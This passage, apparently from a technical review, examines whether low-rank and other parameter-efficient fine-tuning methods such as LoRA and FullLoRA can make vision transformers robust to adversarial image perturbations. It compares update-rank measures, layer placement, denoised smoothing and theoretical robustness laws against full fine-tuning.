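The result does not carry over unchanged to the usual per-pixel budgets. There, the smallest attack on the linearised network changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of w. If w is (3, 1), the Euclidean attack moves along (3, 1) and the per-pixel attack along (1, 1), which need not lie in the row space of the Jacobian. PGD also recomputes the gradient after each step, so the Jacobian and its row space can change during an attack.

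The larger difficulty is that a deep network's Jacobian differs between images, because different ReLUs are active and the attention weights change. A linear classifier has the same Jacobian everywhere, so all of its shortest attacks lie in one small space. In a deep network, ten directions for each of 50,000 training images could together span all 768 dimensions of a hidden layer.

This matters for LoRA because its correction BA ignores any change η in the layer's input for which Aη = 0:

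(W + BA)η = Wη

At rank 16 and width 768, A maps a space of at least 752 dimensions to zero. If attacks move the layer's inputs in more than 16 independent directions, the update cannot respond separately to all of them. But suppressing the strongest few might be enough if corrections elsewhere handle the others. Attacks that look unrelated in the pixels may also move some hidden layer's activations in the same few directions, and one low-rank update there could weaken them all.

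*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives some evidence on which stretches matter. Attacks on trained networks aligned strongly with the directions that the Jacobian stretched most at each image, and less with those it stretched less. Adversarial training greatly reduced these local stretches on 200 test images, as did a penalty on the stretching at each training input. Penalising the spectral norms of the weight matrices had almost no effect compared with standard training. This is a problem for any argument that only applies the Eckart–Young bound to one frozen matrix, because adversarial training mainly reduces the local stretching rather than the norm of that matrix.

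Liu and colleagues also measured a different kind of rank in 1,000 images, treating each colour channel as a matrix and comparing its singular values before and after an attack. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero for ImageNet, and about 80% for CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. Even if every perturbation had rank one as a matrix, the perturbations of different images could point in different directions. A rank-one perturbation of a 224 by 224 channel is a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern, and such perturbations can together span all 50,176 pixel directions.

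In their attack experiments, Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, on gradients from a reference model and a separate set of images. They then restricted attacks on other models to the compressed space. The attacks used only the target model's outputs. With the restriction, they were more effective and needed fewer queries. Attack directions must therefore overlap to some extent across images and models, but the experiments do not test whether they overlap enough for a rank-16 correction inside a vision transformer.

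### Low-rank weights and low-rank updates

Adversarial training sometimes produces lower-rank weight matrices, which might seem to favour LoRA. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) found this in fully connected and convolutional networks. The first weight matrix of the fully connected network looked like noise after standard training, but after adversarial training it was visibly sparser and closer to low rank, with strongly correlated patterns.

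But LoRA restricts the difference between the old and new weights, and the new weights themselves can have any rank. If W is the frozen matrix and W′ the adapted one:

rank(W′ − W) ≥ rank(W) − rank(W′)

Reducing a full-rank 768 by 768 matrix to rank 100 takes an update of rank at least 668. Adding a rank-one update to the identity matrix usually leaves it with full rank.

Effective rank, the softer measure in the 2019 experiments, can fall because most of a matrix's singular values shrink, which takes a high-rank update, or because one singular value grows until it dominates, which takes a rank-one update. We therefore can't infer from the finding about low-rank weights what rank of update would make a standard backbone robust.

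An update that changes few weights can still have high rank. For example, changing only the 768 diagonal entries of a matrix can produce a full-rank update. A similar sparse method, which trains selected existing weights, beat ordinary LoRA in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### Measuring the rank of an update

One way to find the rank that robustness requires is to fine-tune every weight adversarially, subtract the pretrained weights and measure the rank of the difference. The exact rank is almost always full, because training leaves at least a tiny change in every direction. Researchers therefore use measures that discount tiny changes, but these can give very different results for the same matrix.

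*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares five measures of rank. Three of them use the energy of a direction, which is its squared singular value. The table applies each measure to the diagonal matrix with four entries of 10 and four of 1, this time treated as an update. It also gives Altaf's averages, as percentages of the maximum rank, for an instruction-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and for random matrices of the same shapes.

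| Measure | Definition | Diagonal example (maximum 8) | Fine-tuning update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 8 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1 | 5.4 | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Energy rank | Directions needed to hold 90% of the total energy | 4 | 54.1% | 71.6% |
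| Participation ratio | 1 divided by the sum of the squared energy shares | 4.1 | 38.1% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | Total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction | 4.0 | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The fine-tuning update looks almost like noise by the threshold count but is 4.5 times as concentrated as noise by stable rank. Both descriptions are correct because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. A figure such as "97% of full rank" means little without the corresponding value for a random matrix.

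The energy rank is the most directly relevant of the five for judging LoRA, since it is the rank at which the best approximation keeps 90% of an update's energy. Altaf cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues (2024) that language-model updates need 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks to reach this level. But energy measures only size, and a weak direction could matter more to the classifier than a strong one.

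Altaf recommends also checking whether low numerical precision has erased part of the update and comparing the result with training on other data. In the earliest runs, which stored the weights at 16-bit precision, 77–98% of the weights never changed, so the measured rank was largely due to rounding. In the comparisons, text with scrambled word order gave the most concentrated update, with a stable rank of 4.2% of the maximum, although it contained little to learn. Preference training with half the labels reversed at random gave nearly the same stable rank as training on the real labels (5.5% against 5.3%). For adversarial fine-tuning, the matching controls would be equally long runs on clean images and on images with random noise of the same size as the attacks.

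Comparing the whole weight matrix before and after training is a poor substitute for measuring the update, because a small update of any rank can leave most of a large matrix's spectrum nearly unchanged. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, made this comparison for LLaMA3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on commonsense questions. The largest singular values grew and the rest hardly changed, which they took as support for low-rank methods, but they had no noise baseline. Altaf added a random update to another language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and matched its size to that of the model's real post-training update. The effective rank of the weights changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 59.5% to about 5%.

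*Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) reports effective ranks for CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 vision backbones after full fine-tuning on clean images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were pretrained on images without labels. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with ranks again as percentages of the maximum.

| Backbone | Effective rank, attention | Effective rank, feed-forward | Clean accuracy, full fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, LoRA |
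|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.7% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| DINOv2 | 24.8% | 37.1% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| DINOv3 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

In a matrix with 768 singular values, 4.8% would be about 37 directions, 37.1% would be about 285, and rank 16 would be 2.1%. Yet LoRA came within a point of full fine-tuning on all three backbones, including the two whose full updates were spread over many directions. Full fine-tuning can evidently use a much higher rank than the task requires.

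Effective rank also depends on how long training lasts. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 for 100 epochs on PASCAL VOC, a dataset for labelling each pixel of an image by object. Between epochs 10 and 100, the effective rank rose from 10.5% to 31.4% of the maximum, while the validation score fell from 78.0% to 74.0%. A high rank after a long adversarial run could therefore partly reflect its length.

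Nobody appears to have published the measured rank of an adversarial fine-tuning update. Measuring it with clean and random-noise controls would show whether training on attacks causes full fine-tuning to change the weights in more directions. It would not establish a minimum rank for robustness, for the same reason that the CLIP and DINOv2 figures do not establish one for clean accuracy. Varying LoRA's rank under otherwise identical adversarial training, as Yuan and colleagues did for FullLoRA, tests the effect of restricting rank more directly, provided that the learning rate is set separately for each rank and training is long enough for each to approach its best performance.

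## Which layers need trainable parameters

Low-rank updates in successive layers can combine into a larger change, so their effect depends partly on which layers have them. A common claim is that robustness must start at the first layer, which most lightweight methods leave frozen.

### The argument from depth

An adversarial attack perturbs the input pixels. If the first trainable part of a vision transformer is in the tenth block, nine frozen blocks have already processed the attacked image and may have mixed the perturbation with class information. Modules confined to the attention layers have a similar problem, even if every block has one, because a residual connection carries part of the perturbation around the attention layer to the frozen feed-forward layer. On this view, early layers must be trainable, and adding modules only to late layers or only to attention is not enough.

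A small example shows what a trainable first layer could do. The first layer of a vision transformer, the patch embedding, turns the colour values of each patch into a vector. Suppose one entry of the vector is the average of these values, and another is their average with alternating signs, which responds to fine stripes. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move either entry by up to 0.031. This barely affects the first entry, which ranges from 0 to 1 across patches. But if natural stripes rarely move the second entry by more than 0.01, the attack can move it over three times as much as most natural stripes do.

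A trainable patch embedding could shrink the stripe entry. If the embedding is frozen, every later weight matrix that takes the entry as input must give it little weight. A rank-one correction can do this for one matrix, but the LoRA that Hua and colleagues tested changes only the query and value matrices, so the key matrices and feed-forward parts would still respond to the stripes. A trainable layer norm would need fewer trainable parameters. It standardises each vector, then multiplies every entry by its own scale and adds a bias, so setting one scale to zero would remove the stripes for the whole attention or feed-forward part that follows.

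Freezing the first layer therefore makes robustness harder to achieve in this example, but not impossible. The argument that frozen features cap robust accuracy is strongest when all the trainable parts come late in the network, because they cannot undo feature collisions in the frozen layers before them. It is much weaker when LoRA is applied in every block, because only the patch embedding comes before the first trainable correction.

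### Where FullLoRA adds parameters

Yuan and colleagues based FullLoRA on the argument from depth and on their comparison of standard and adversarially trained weights. They trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 five times each way and averaged the absolute values of each type of parameter in each of the 12 blocks. The scales and biases of the layer norms, which ordinary LoRA freezes, differed most.

This comparison can miss large changes elsewhere. Reversing the signs of half the entries in a weight matrix would greatly change what it computes but not the entries' average absolute value. The finding about layer norms still raises a difficulty for LoRA. Changing all 768 scales is equivalent to multiplying the next weight matrix by a diagonal matrix, which can produce a full-rank change that a rank-32 correction cannot match exactly.

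Yuan and colleagues responded by adding a trainable layer norm, LN, to each LoRA correction:

h = Wx + BA · LN(x)

The frozen term Wx does not pass through the new layer norm, so the correction still acts in at most r directions. A different matrix A could have the same effect as the new scales. The layer norm does add a constant shift and divide each vector by its standard deviation, but the division changes little where a frozen layer norm has already standardised the vector. If the added layer norm helps, it may be largely because it makes training easier.

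FullLoRA puts these modules in the patch embedding, the attention and feed-forward parts, and the final classifier. The table shows how each addition affects accuracy, in per cent, for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and corrections of rank 32. Plain LoRA here covers the query, key and value matrices and both feed-forward matrices in every block. Yuan and colleagues trained each version for 40 epochs on images attacked with ten-step PGD.

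| Trainable parts | Trainable parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in attention and feed-forward parts | 4.72 | 84.11 | 49.96 | 45.13 |
| The same, plus classifier | 4.74 | 84.36 | 50.31 | 45.59 |
| The same, plus patch embedding | 4.74 | 84.21 | 50.49 | 45.67 |
| The same, plus both | 4.77 | 85.55 | 50.83 | 46.26 |
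| FullLoRA (all of these, with added layer norms) | 4.85 | 87.12 | 51.38 | 46.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 | 82.83 | 52.85 | 48.26 |

Under AutoAttack, plain LoRA was 3.13 points less accurate than full fine-tuning. Correcting the patch embedding recovered 0.54 points, and correcting the classifier recovered 0.46. Correcting both recovered 1.13 points, and adding the layer norms recovered another 0.68. The standard deviation over five runs of FullLoRA was 0.09 points, so these gains are probably real. Early layers therefore help a little, but these results don't show that they matter more than later ones.

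Early layers are also far from sufficient by themselves. Training only the patch embedding gave 15.13% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and training only the layer norms gave 20.97%. Clean accuracy was also low, at 41.14% and 35.64%. These runs don't separate the effect of placement from the effect of size, because each trained about 0.04 million parameters, less than 1% as many as LoRA. The classifier started from random values and may have stayed frozen, since the parameter counts for these two runs do not seem to include it. If so, both runs' scores understate what the trained layers could do.

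Raising FullLoRA's rank brought diminishing returns. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.10% at rank 8, 45.82% at rank 16, 46.94% at rank 32 and 47.12% at rank 64. At rank 8, FullLoRA has 1.27 million trainable parameters and almost exactly matches the robust accuracy of plain LoRA at rank 32, which has 4.72 million. The extra modules thus improved robust accuracy about as much as quadrupling the rank did. The last doubling of the rank added only 0.18 points, so rank alone probably doesn't explain the remaining shortfall of 1.14 points. However, Yuan and colleagues give a single learning rate for FullLoRA, and higher ranks might do better with a different one.

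### The remaining shortfall on other datasets

Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes of small images), Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) and ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent. The FullLoRA figures are averages over five runs, except on ImageNet.

| Dataset | LoRA | FullLoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of LoRA's shortfall that FullLoRA recovered |
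|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.13 | 46.97 | 48.26 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53 | 25.80 | 27.49 | 66% |
| TinyImageNet | 18.42 | 20.80 | 22.07 | 65% |
| Imagenette | 60.00 | 64.02 | 67.60 | 53% |
| ImageNet | 42.32 | 45.17 | 47.39 | 56% |

Networks with standard training had zero robust accuracy on all five datasets. With every pretrained backbone weight frozen, FullLoRA reached 94% to 97% of the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning. Most of the robustness gained by full fine-tuning can therefore be achieved without unfreezing the backbone.

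The remaining shortfall was largest on Imagenette, at 3.58 points, and on ImageNet, at 2.22. The Imagenette figure is imprecise because the test set has only 500 images, and 3.58 points is about 18 of them. FullLoRA also cut the shortfall on CIFAR-10 with other networks, from 4.85 to 1.27 points on ViT-S, a smaller vision transformer, and from 3.49 to 2.36 points on Swin-B.

None of these scores is a cap on robust accuracy, because the results of both FullLoRA and full fine-tuning depend on the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, replacing the usual loss with MART, which puts more weight on misclassified examples, raised FullLoRA's robust accuracy to 47.66% with the same trainable parameters. When Yuan and colleagues sped up full fine-tuning with AGAT, which discards some of the image patches, it reached only 42.86%, about four points below FullLoRA with ordinary adversarial training. FullLoRA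 had 4.29 points more clean accuracy than ordinary full fine-tuning, so part of its shortfall may reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how far the adapted weights were from the fully fine-tuned ones. LoRA hardly reduced the distance, while FullLoRA came closer. The FullLoRA measurement is doubtful because it merges the added layer norms into the frozen ones, although the frozen terms never pass through the added norms. The LoRA measurement doesn't have this problem. It confirms that a lightweight method need not approximate the fully fine-tuned weights, since LoRA's robust accuracy still came within about three points of full fine-tuning's.

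### Prompts at different depths

*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* tests the effect of depth by spreading 96 prompt vectors over different numbers of ViT-B's blocks, which keeps the number of trained parameters fixed. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 18.34% with all 96 in the first block, 21.07% with 48 in each of the first two and 24.83% with 24 in each of the first four. Spreading them over six, eight or all 12 blocks added less than another point. The paper's explanation is that prompts at the input leave the vulnerable feature extractor unchanged, while prompts inside the blocks modify it. Training the patch embedding as well had a much larger effect than it did with LoRA, raising the robust accuracy of deep prompts from 26.75% to 38.27%, but it also more than tripled the number of trainable parameters. The value of a trainable first layer seems to depend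 on how much the other trainable parts can change. This combination was still well below full fine-tuning, which reached 53.41%, and under AutoAttack it scored 19.90% against 34.77% for full fine-tuning.

### Freezing whole early blocks

A more direct test of early layers is to freeze them and retrain everything after them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, did this with ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers form four large blocks. They pretrained the first three blocks on one of three label-free tasks (filling in missing patches, recognising an image's rotation, or solving a jigsaw of its pieces). They then randomly initialised the rest of the network and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10, with the pretrained blocks either frozen or trainable. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under PGD-20 with a budget of about 8/255.

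| Images used in pretraining | Pretrained blocks | Missing patches | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Frozen | 37.65 | 45.10 | 32.59 |
| With random noise | Frozen | 30.57 | 34.23 | 33.84 |
| Attacked | Trainable | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |
| Clean | Trainable | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |

When pretraining included attacked images, freezing the early blocks lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 17.0 points, even though the trainable last block contains well over half of ResNet-50's weights. Plain LoRA on ViT-B lost only about three points with far fewer trainable parameters, which were spread over all the blocks. The networks and pretraining differ too much for an exact comparison, but the number of trainable parameters matters less than which layers they can change.

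However, these results are weak evidence about non-robust features, because the frozen blocks had been trained against attacks. Freezing also lowered clean accuracy, from 84.50% to 72.76% for the jigsaw task, which suggests that the frozen features were poorly suited to CIFAR-10's classes. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) describes the result as expected, since freezing early layers also does worse in ordinary transfer learning. Chen and colleagues do not report results for frozen blocks pretrained on clean images, which would be the most relevant case for the cap.

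Pretraining on attacked images was better than pretraining on noisy ones by 10.87 points for the rotation task and 7.08 for missing patches, but worse by 1.25 for the jigsaw. So the robustness of frozen early layers can matter a good deal, but the pretraining task can matter just as much. When all the blocks were trainable, clean and attacked pretraining gave nearly the same robust accuracy.

### Where robust and standard networks differ

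Another approach is to compare trained networks layer by layer. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the 3 by 3 filters of 71 publicly available robust networks, covering 13 architectures, with those of standard networks of the same architectures. They scaled every filter to the same maximum, expressed its shape in terms of a few basic patterns, and measured how much the distribution of shapes differed between robust and standard networks.

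On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference between standard and robust filters was small through much of the network, grew with depth and peaked in the last fifth. The first layer's filters also differed strongly, but this difference disappeared when the measurement included the second layer's filters. In the deepest layers, the standard filters mostly resembled simple blurs, while the robust ones were more varied.

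The first-layer result suggests a possible mechanism for the argument from depth. Many robust networks had first-layer filters that only summed the colour channels at each pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that such a filter, followed by a ReLU, works as a threshold. If the sum is below the threshold both with and without the attack, the output is zero either way and the perturbation disappears. In one robust network, they found that these filters removed perturbations from parts of an image, such as the animal or the background. ViT-B has no ReLU directly after its patch embedding, so training that layer would not provide the same mechanism. This may be one reason ViT-B gained so little from the extra LoRA module.

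A difference between finished networks does not show that a layer had to change. The deepest layers also differed strongly. That fits the small gain from adapting the classifier as well as the argument from depth fits the gain from adapting the patch embedding. Filter shapes are also a poor guide to robustness. The overall difference in filter shapes was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.01 on ImageNet, although the robust ImageNet networks averaged 30.8% robust accuracy and standard training typically gives almost none. The ImageNet comparison excluded the first layer because its filters are larger, so it cannot test the threshold mechanism.

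Curvature measurements point to the middle of the network instead. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) estimated how sharply CLIP's loss curves as the weights in each block change. In ViT-B/32, a version with 32-by-32-pixel patches, the average curvature per parameter was highest in blocks 4 to 8, counting from 0, and much lower in the first four blocks and the last one. Another part of the paper places the strongest curvature in the late blocks, so the location is not entirely settled.

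Curvature does not show which blocks must change to resist attacks. Small weight changes in a high-curvature block have a large effect on the loss, but a flat block could still need a large change. Chopra and colleagues used the curvature measurements to decide where to perturb the weights during training, so that the network would learn to tolerate such changes. Choosing the perturbations by curvature raised an average of several adversarial accuracy scores from 17.2% to 22.2%. This suggests that the middle blocks matter for training, but the experiment did not vary which blocks had trainable parameters.

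The final method, GRACE, trains rank-64 LoRA corrections on frozen CLIP weights. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, it reached 25.44% robust accuracy, between the 24.40% and 26.80% of two earlier methods that do not use LoRA. Its clean accuracy stayed at 74.21%, while theirs fell to 52.54% and 58.20%. The robust accuracy figures use only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might lower them. Even so, freezing CLIP's original weights did not put GRACE at an obvious disadvantage.

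### A denoiser before a frozen classifier

The strongest counterexample to a general cap is a module placed before the frozen network, where feature collisions in that network cannot limit it. In principle, a sufficiently powerful module could classify the image itself and pass on a stock picture of the right class. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced a practical version, with a trained denoiser in front of a frozen standard classifier. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no perturbation of Euclidean length below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.98 and p₂ = 0.02, this length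 is 0.51. For perturbations up to about 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised the share of images with a guaranteed correct label from 4% to 33%. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reached 71.1% with an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and a stronger standard classifier, without training either. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the classifier as well raised the guaranteed share only from 63.0% to 65.5%. But the ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters, more than the 305 million of the classifier it protects, and a length of 0.5 is far below the 12.2 that a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows. A small module in front of a frozen network might still fall well short at the usual perturbation limits.

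## What theory says about weights that are frozen or barely move

Theorists have proved limits on robustness for networks in which most weights are frozen or barely change. Some of these limits hold for every setting of the trainable parameters, which is necessary for a cap on robust accuracy. Most of these results assume that the weights start out random, but a pretrained backbone's weights are not random.

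### The universal law of robustness

A network that memorises noisy labels must change steeply somewhere, and more steeply the fewer parameters it has. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved this for almost any kind of model. Suppose there are n training examples, each with an input of d dimensions and length about 1 and a label between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise of variance σ², so even someone who knew the true relationship would have a mean squared error of σ². If a model with p parameters gets its training error at least ε below this level, then with high probability, and up to constants and logarithms:

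Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as n and d grow takes roughly nd.

The proof relies on an assumption called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of many variables is almost constant on most inputs. For any function with Lipschitz constant L and any t, with c a constant of the data distribution:

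P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, the function differs from its average by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. Now take a single function, chosen before anyone draws the data, and let the labels be random, either +1 or −1. The function cannot be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others, so its chance of fitting all n examples is only about exp(−nd/L²). If training can choose among N such functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most:

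exp( log N − nd/L² )

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/log N. A finite set of functions with log N roughly equal to p can approximate every setting of p bounded parameters, which gives the law. The law is close to the best possible, because a function with a smooth bump at every training point can fit any labels while keeping its Lipschitz constant bounded, and n(d + 1) numbers are enough to describe the bumps.

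### Counting only the trainable parameters

Bubeck and Sellke's proof covers frozen weights, although they do not discuss them. N counts the functions that training can choose among. If pretraining fixed θ without using the downstream data, each setting of φ gives one function and the frozen weights add no others, so p is the number of trainable parameters. A backbone with a billion frozen weights and a thousand trainable ones therefore counts as a thousand-parameter model. The argument fails if pretraining included the downstream examples, because the frozen weights could already have memorised some of the noise.

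In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on ViT-B, full fine-tuning trained 85.15 million parameters and plain LoRA trained 4.72 million. With everything else equal, the lower bound for LoRA is higher by a factor of:

√(85.15 / 4.72) ≈ 4.2

This compares two lower bounds, not the Lipschitz constants of two networks, so it does not establish a cap. A lower bound below 1 is also uninformative here. Inputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so any function that equals +1 at one input and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

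The table gives √(nd/p) for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, leaving out constants and logarithms. One column sets d to 3,072, the number of colour values in an image, and the other sets it to 40, an estimate Bubeck and Sellke cite for the effective dimension of ImageNet, which is roughly the number of independent ways its images vary.

| Adaptation of ViT-B | Trainable parameters | √(nd/p) for d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) for d = 40 |
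|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 million | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| LoRA (Yuan and colleagues) | 4.72 million | 5.7 | 0.65 |
| LoRA (Hua and colleagues) | 0.6 million | 16 | 1.8 |
| Linear probing | 7,690 | 141 | 16 |

With d = 40, the law doesn't meaningfully constrain either full fine-tuning or the larger LoRA. Bubeck and Sellke warn that the right dimension is uncertain and could be higher. For ImageNet, they roughly estimate that it is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, which would mean that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but they call this reasoning highly speculative.

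The constants make the bound weaker still. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves a version with explicit ones, in which the bound is:

(ε/512) · √(nd/Q), with Q = p · log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ)

W is the range of the parameters, J is the rate at which the outputs change with them, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. W and J are at least 1 and ε is at most 1, so Q is at least 18.3 million for the larger LoRA. Even with d = 3,072 and c = 1, the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant is at most 0.006. The law describes how robustness scales with the number of parameters, but it proves nothing about this network.

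The measurements do not follow the parameter count closely either. On a standard ViT-B, Hua and colleagues' LoRA was far more robust than their larger adapters. FullLoRA at rank 8 matched plain LoRA at rank 32, although the law's lower bound is 1.9 times as high for FullLoRA.

### Whether the law's assumptions hold

The law needs label noise, because without it some smooth function in the model might fit the data perfectly. But few of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong. Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting the noise level σ² as the part of the task that good models still get wrong, but the theorem does not cover this interpretation.

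The requirement to fit below the noise level is more of a problem for adversarial fine-tuning. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches that level could avoid the law, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Hua and colleagues kept the epoch that did best on validation images, which is a form of early stopping. If their network does not fit the noise in its training labels, the law does not apply.

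Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. A mixture of such distributions may not satisfy it, but Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers mixtures with a limited number of components. It is unknown whether photographs fit either description. Peter shows that a weaker condition, which allows large deviations to be more common, gives the same bound if Q is at most 61n. For CIFAR-10 this limit is about 3 million, far below the larger LoRA's Q of at least 18.3 million. Past the limit, the guaranteed bound is multiplied by about √(n/Q). The ratio between LoRA and full fine-tuning would then rise from 4.2 to about 18, but both bounds would be much smaller than before. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) assumes only that inputs are bounded. Peter summarises its bound as being of order √(n/p), which is about 0.1 for the larger LoRA.

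The limit on the size of the parameters matters less, because the size enters the bound only through a logarithm. For two-layer ReLU networks, Shmalo (2026) proved the law without any limit in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, though the bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. LoRA sets no such limit, however, and Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks that violate the law by using enormous weights.

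A method that uses the training data to choose which weights to train may have much more capacity than its parameter count suggests. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) shows that the effective number of parameters in a pruned network, where most weights are zero, is the number of remaining weights plus the information that their positions contain about the training data. The same reasoning should apply when the other weights are frozen instead of zero. Choosing 3.6% of ViT-B's 86 million weights gives 3.1 million trainable values, but the choice of positions can hold up to about 19 million bits. LoRA's positions are fixed in advance, so they should add nothing to its capacity.

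### Random features that never change

Having enough parameters for the law does not make a model robust. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied a network with a frozen random first layer, which is the simplest version of linear probing:

f(x) = θᵀ φ(Vx)

V is a random matrix that produces k features, φ is the activation function, and training changes only θ. Gradient descent fits θ to N noisy labels using clean inputs. Bombari and colleagues measure the sensitivity of the result at a new input z:

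S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖

To a first approximation, an attack whose length is 1% of the input's length can change the output by up to 1% of the sensitivity S(z). For a model to be robust, S(z) must therefore stay bounded as the problem grows. But S(z) provably grows at least as fast as N^(1/6), no matter how many features there are. This result holds when k is much larger than both N and d, N is somewhat smaller than d^(3/2), and the activation's average slope over Gaussian inputs is not zero.

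The reason is that θ must fit the noise. The sensitivity this causes depends on how strongly the gradients of the features at z align with the features of the training images, relative to how similar the training images' features are to one another. Both quantities grow in proportion to k, so adding features does not help. The alignment is much weaker for activations whose average slope is zero, such as φ(x) = x². In experiments on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sensitivity with x² kept falling as the width grew, but with tanh it appeared to level off.

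Bombari and colleagues then replaced the random features with tangent features, which are the derivatives of a two-layer network's output with respect to its random initial weights. They describe how the network behaves when training changes its weights so little that the output is almost linear in the change. These features are fixed too, but the result is different. For even activations, those with φ(−x) = φ(x), the sensitivity is at most of order:

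log k · √(Nd/p)

This matches Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound up to the logarithm, so the model becomes robust once it has sufficiently more than Nd parameters. With tanh, which is not an even function, the sensitivity in the experiments levelled off at about ten times the value for x². Whether a model with fixed features can be robust depends on which features they are, and even features from random weights can allow it.

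Neither theorem caps the robust accuracy of adversarial linear probing. Both concern only the θ that gradient descent finds on clean inputs. In the two-coordinate example with features a and b, adversarial training found a robust θ that clean training missed. Pretraining also changes the features, and Hua and colleagues' linear probes were far more robust on robust backbones than on standard ones.

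### Weights that stay near a random start

A theorem on lazy training, in which every weight stays close to its initial value, does cover all settings. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, consider a two-layer network with m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aₛ · ReLU(wₛ · x)

Each output weight aₛ is fixed at +1 or −1, each vector wₛ starts with random Gaussian entries, and the inputs have length 1. Training may move each wₛ by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant. For a given input, with high probability over the initial weights, a single gradient step of length about 1/√d changes the predicted class for every network within this range. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 10% for any data distribution on the unit sphere. This cap applies to any training method that keeps the weights within this range, including adversarial training.

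The proof compares the size of the output with the size of its gradient with respect to the input. At initialization, the neurons' random contributions largely cancel, so the output is typically around 1. Moving each wₛ by C₀/√m changes each neuron's contribution by at most C₀/m and the whole output by at most C₀. The gradient is much larger, with a length of at least √d/4. Small weight changes cannot cancel it, partly because only around √m neurons can switch on or off at a given input. The gradient also stays nearly constant over distances of about 1/√d. A step of length C/√d against the gradient therefore changes the output by about C/4, which reverses its sign if C is large enough.

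Wang, Mianjy and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0 and 1. They trained networks adversarially and, after every step, moved any weights outside the allowed range back into it. With 784-pixel images and attacks of length 0.2, robust accuracy fell quickly to zero when the allowed movement dropped below about 25/√m, where m is the number of neurons, but networks with a slightly larger range fully withstood PGD. For 1,000 neurons the threshold is 0.79 and the initial weight vectors have a length of about 28, so on this easy task a change of less than 3% per neuron was enough to go from no robustness to full robustness to PGD.

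A lightweight method such as LoRA, which does not limit the size of its corrections, could easily exceed such a range. The theorem also applies only in very high dimensions. It requires m to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If this constant is 1, both conditions can hold only when d is above about 3 million. However, the experiments show the predicted pattern in much smaller networks.

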